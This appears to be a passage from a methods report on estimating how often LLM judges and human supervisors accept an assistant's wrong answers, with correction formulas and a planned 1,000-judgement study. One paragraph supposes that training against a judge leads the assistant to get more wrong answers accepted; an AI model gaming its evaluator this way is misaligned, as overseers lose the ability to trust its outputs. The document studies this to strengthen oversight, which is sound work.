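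share right = (A − F) ÷ (T − F)

If a judge with T at 90% and F at 60% accepts 82.5% of the answers, the formula estimates that 75% are right. This estimate is sensitive to F. It would be 79% if F had been measured as 55%, and 70% if F had been measured as 65%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore builds an interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates as well as in A. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrected estimates can become unstable when few answers have human labels, and nothing fully makes up for a poor judge.

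The formula also assumes that T and F are the same for the new answers, which is doubtful when the assistant has changed. Suppose training against the judge raises F from 60% to 80% while the assistant is still right 75% of the time. The judge would now accept 87.5% of answers, and a developer who still used the old 60% would conclude that the assistant is right 92% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it uses new human labels for the answers in question. The tuned estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased metric. But Zhou, Xie and Liu cite a result by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

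### A protocol for 1,000 judgements

The following plan is for a study with 50 supervisors and an assistant that is right about 95% of the time. The answer key marks 2% of correct answers as wrong.

1. Have the assistant answer about 5,100 questions once each. The key will mark about 350 answers wrong, of which about 250 really are.
2. Before anyone judges them, have experts check all 350 and keep 250 confirmed errors. Draw 250 answers at random from those the key marks right.
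3. Fix the number of judgements, the cut-off for acceptance and the analysis in advance, and do not look at the results until the end.
4. Give each supervisor ten wrong answers and ten right ones in random order, without saying how many are wrong. Two people judge each answer, which makes 500 judgements of wrong answers and 500 of right ones.
5. Randomly choose 25 supervisors to answer each question themselves before they see the assistant's answer. Every answer gets one judge from this group and one from the other.
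6. Have everyone read the assistant's answer, rate how likely it is to be right, do whatever checking the study allows, and then give a final rating and a verdict. Pay them by the squared-error rule, and give no feedback until they have finished.
7. Have the experts read the right answers that supervisors rejected, mixed with an equal number that supervisors accepted, without telling them which are which. If the check turns up unexpected errors, extend it to the remaining answers marked right.

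Judging 500 different wrong answers once each would give a slightly more precise estimate, but the experts would have to check twice as many answers. Two judgements per answer also let the researcher estimate ρ instead of assuming it.

The analysis calculates both acceptance rates, then d′ and c, and reweights to 5% errors for any figure that mixes right and wrong answers. The margins should come from a crossed random-effects model, or from repeatedly resampling whole questions and whole people. If supervisors accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the correlations are 0.3 within questions and 0.035 within people, the expected results are:

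| | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 30% | ±5.1 points |
| True acceptance rate | 90% | ±3.3 points |
| d′ | 1.81 | ±0.24 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong, after reweighting | 1.7% | ±0.3 points |

The estimated difference between supervisors who answered first and those who did not is less precise, at about ±8 points, so only a large effect would be detectable. If there is one, each group needs its own false acceptance rate, with a margin of about ±6.5 points.

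These figures are for sessions in which half of the answers are wrong. Collecting 500 judgements of wrong answers at the assistant's real error rate would take 10,000 judgements in all. It takes less work to slip a few dozen of the same wrong answers into the supervisors' ordinary work later and see whether they accept them much more often.

Guessing the human verdict on another 750 wrong answers could narrow the main margin of error from ±5.1 to about ±4.5 points, given an r² of 0.24 between guesses and verdicts. The experts would have to check those 750 answers too, because right answers that the key had marked wrong would distort the guessed rate for the pool. The extra answers are worth adding if a program can do the checking, but probably not if an expert takes longer to check an answer than a supervisor takes to judge one.
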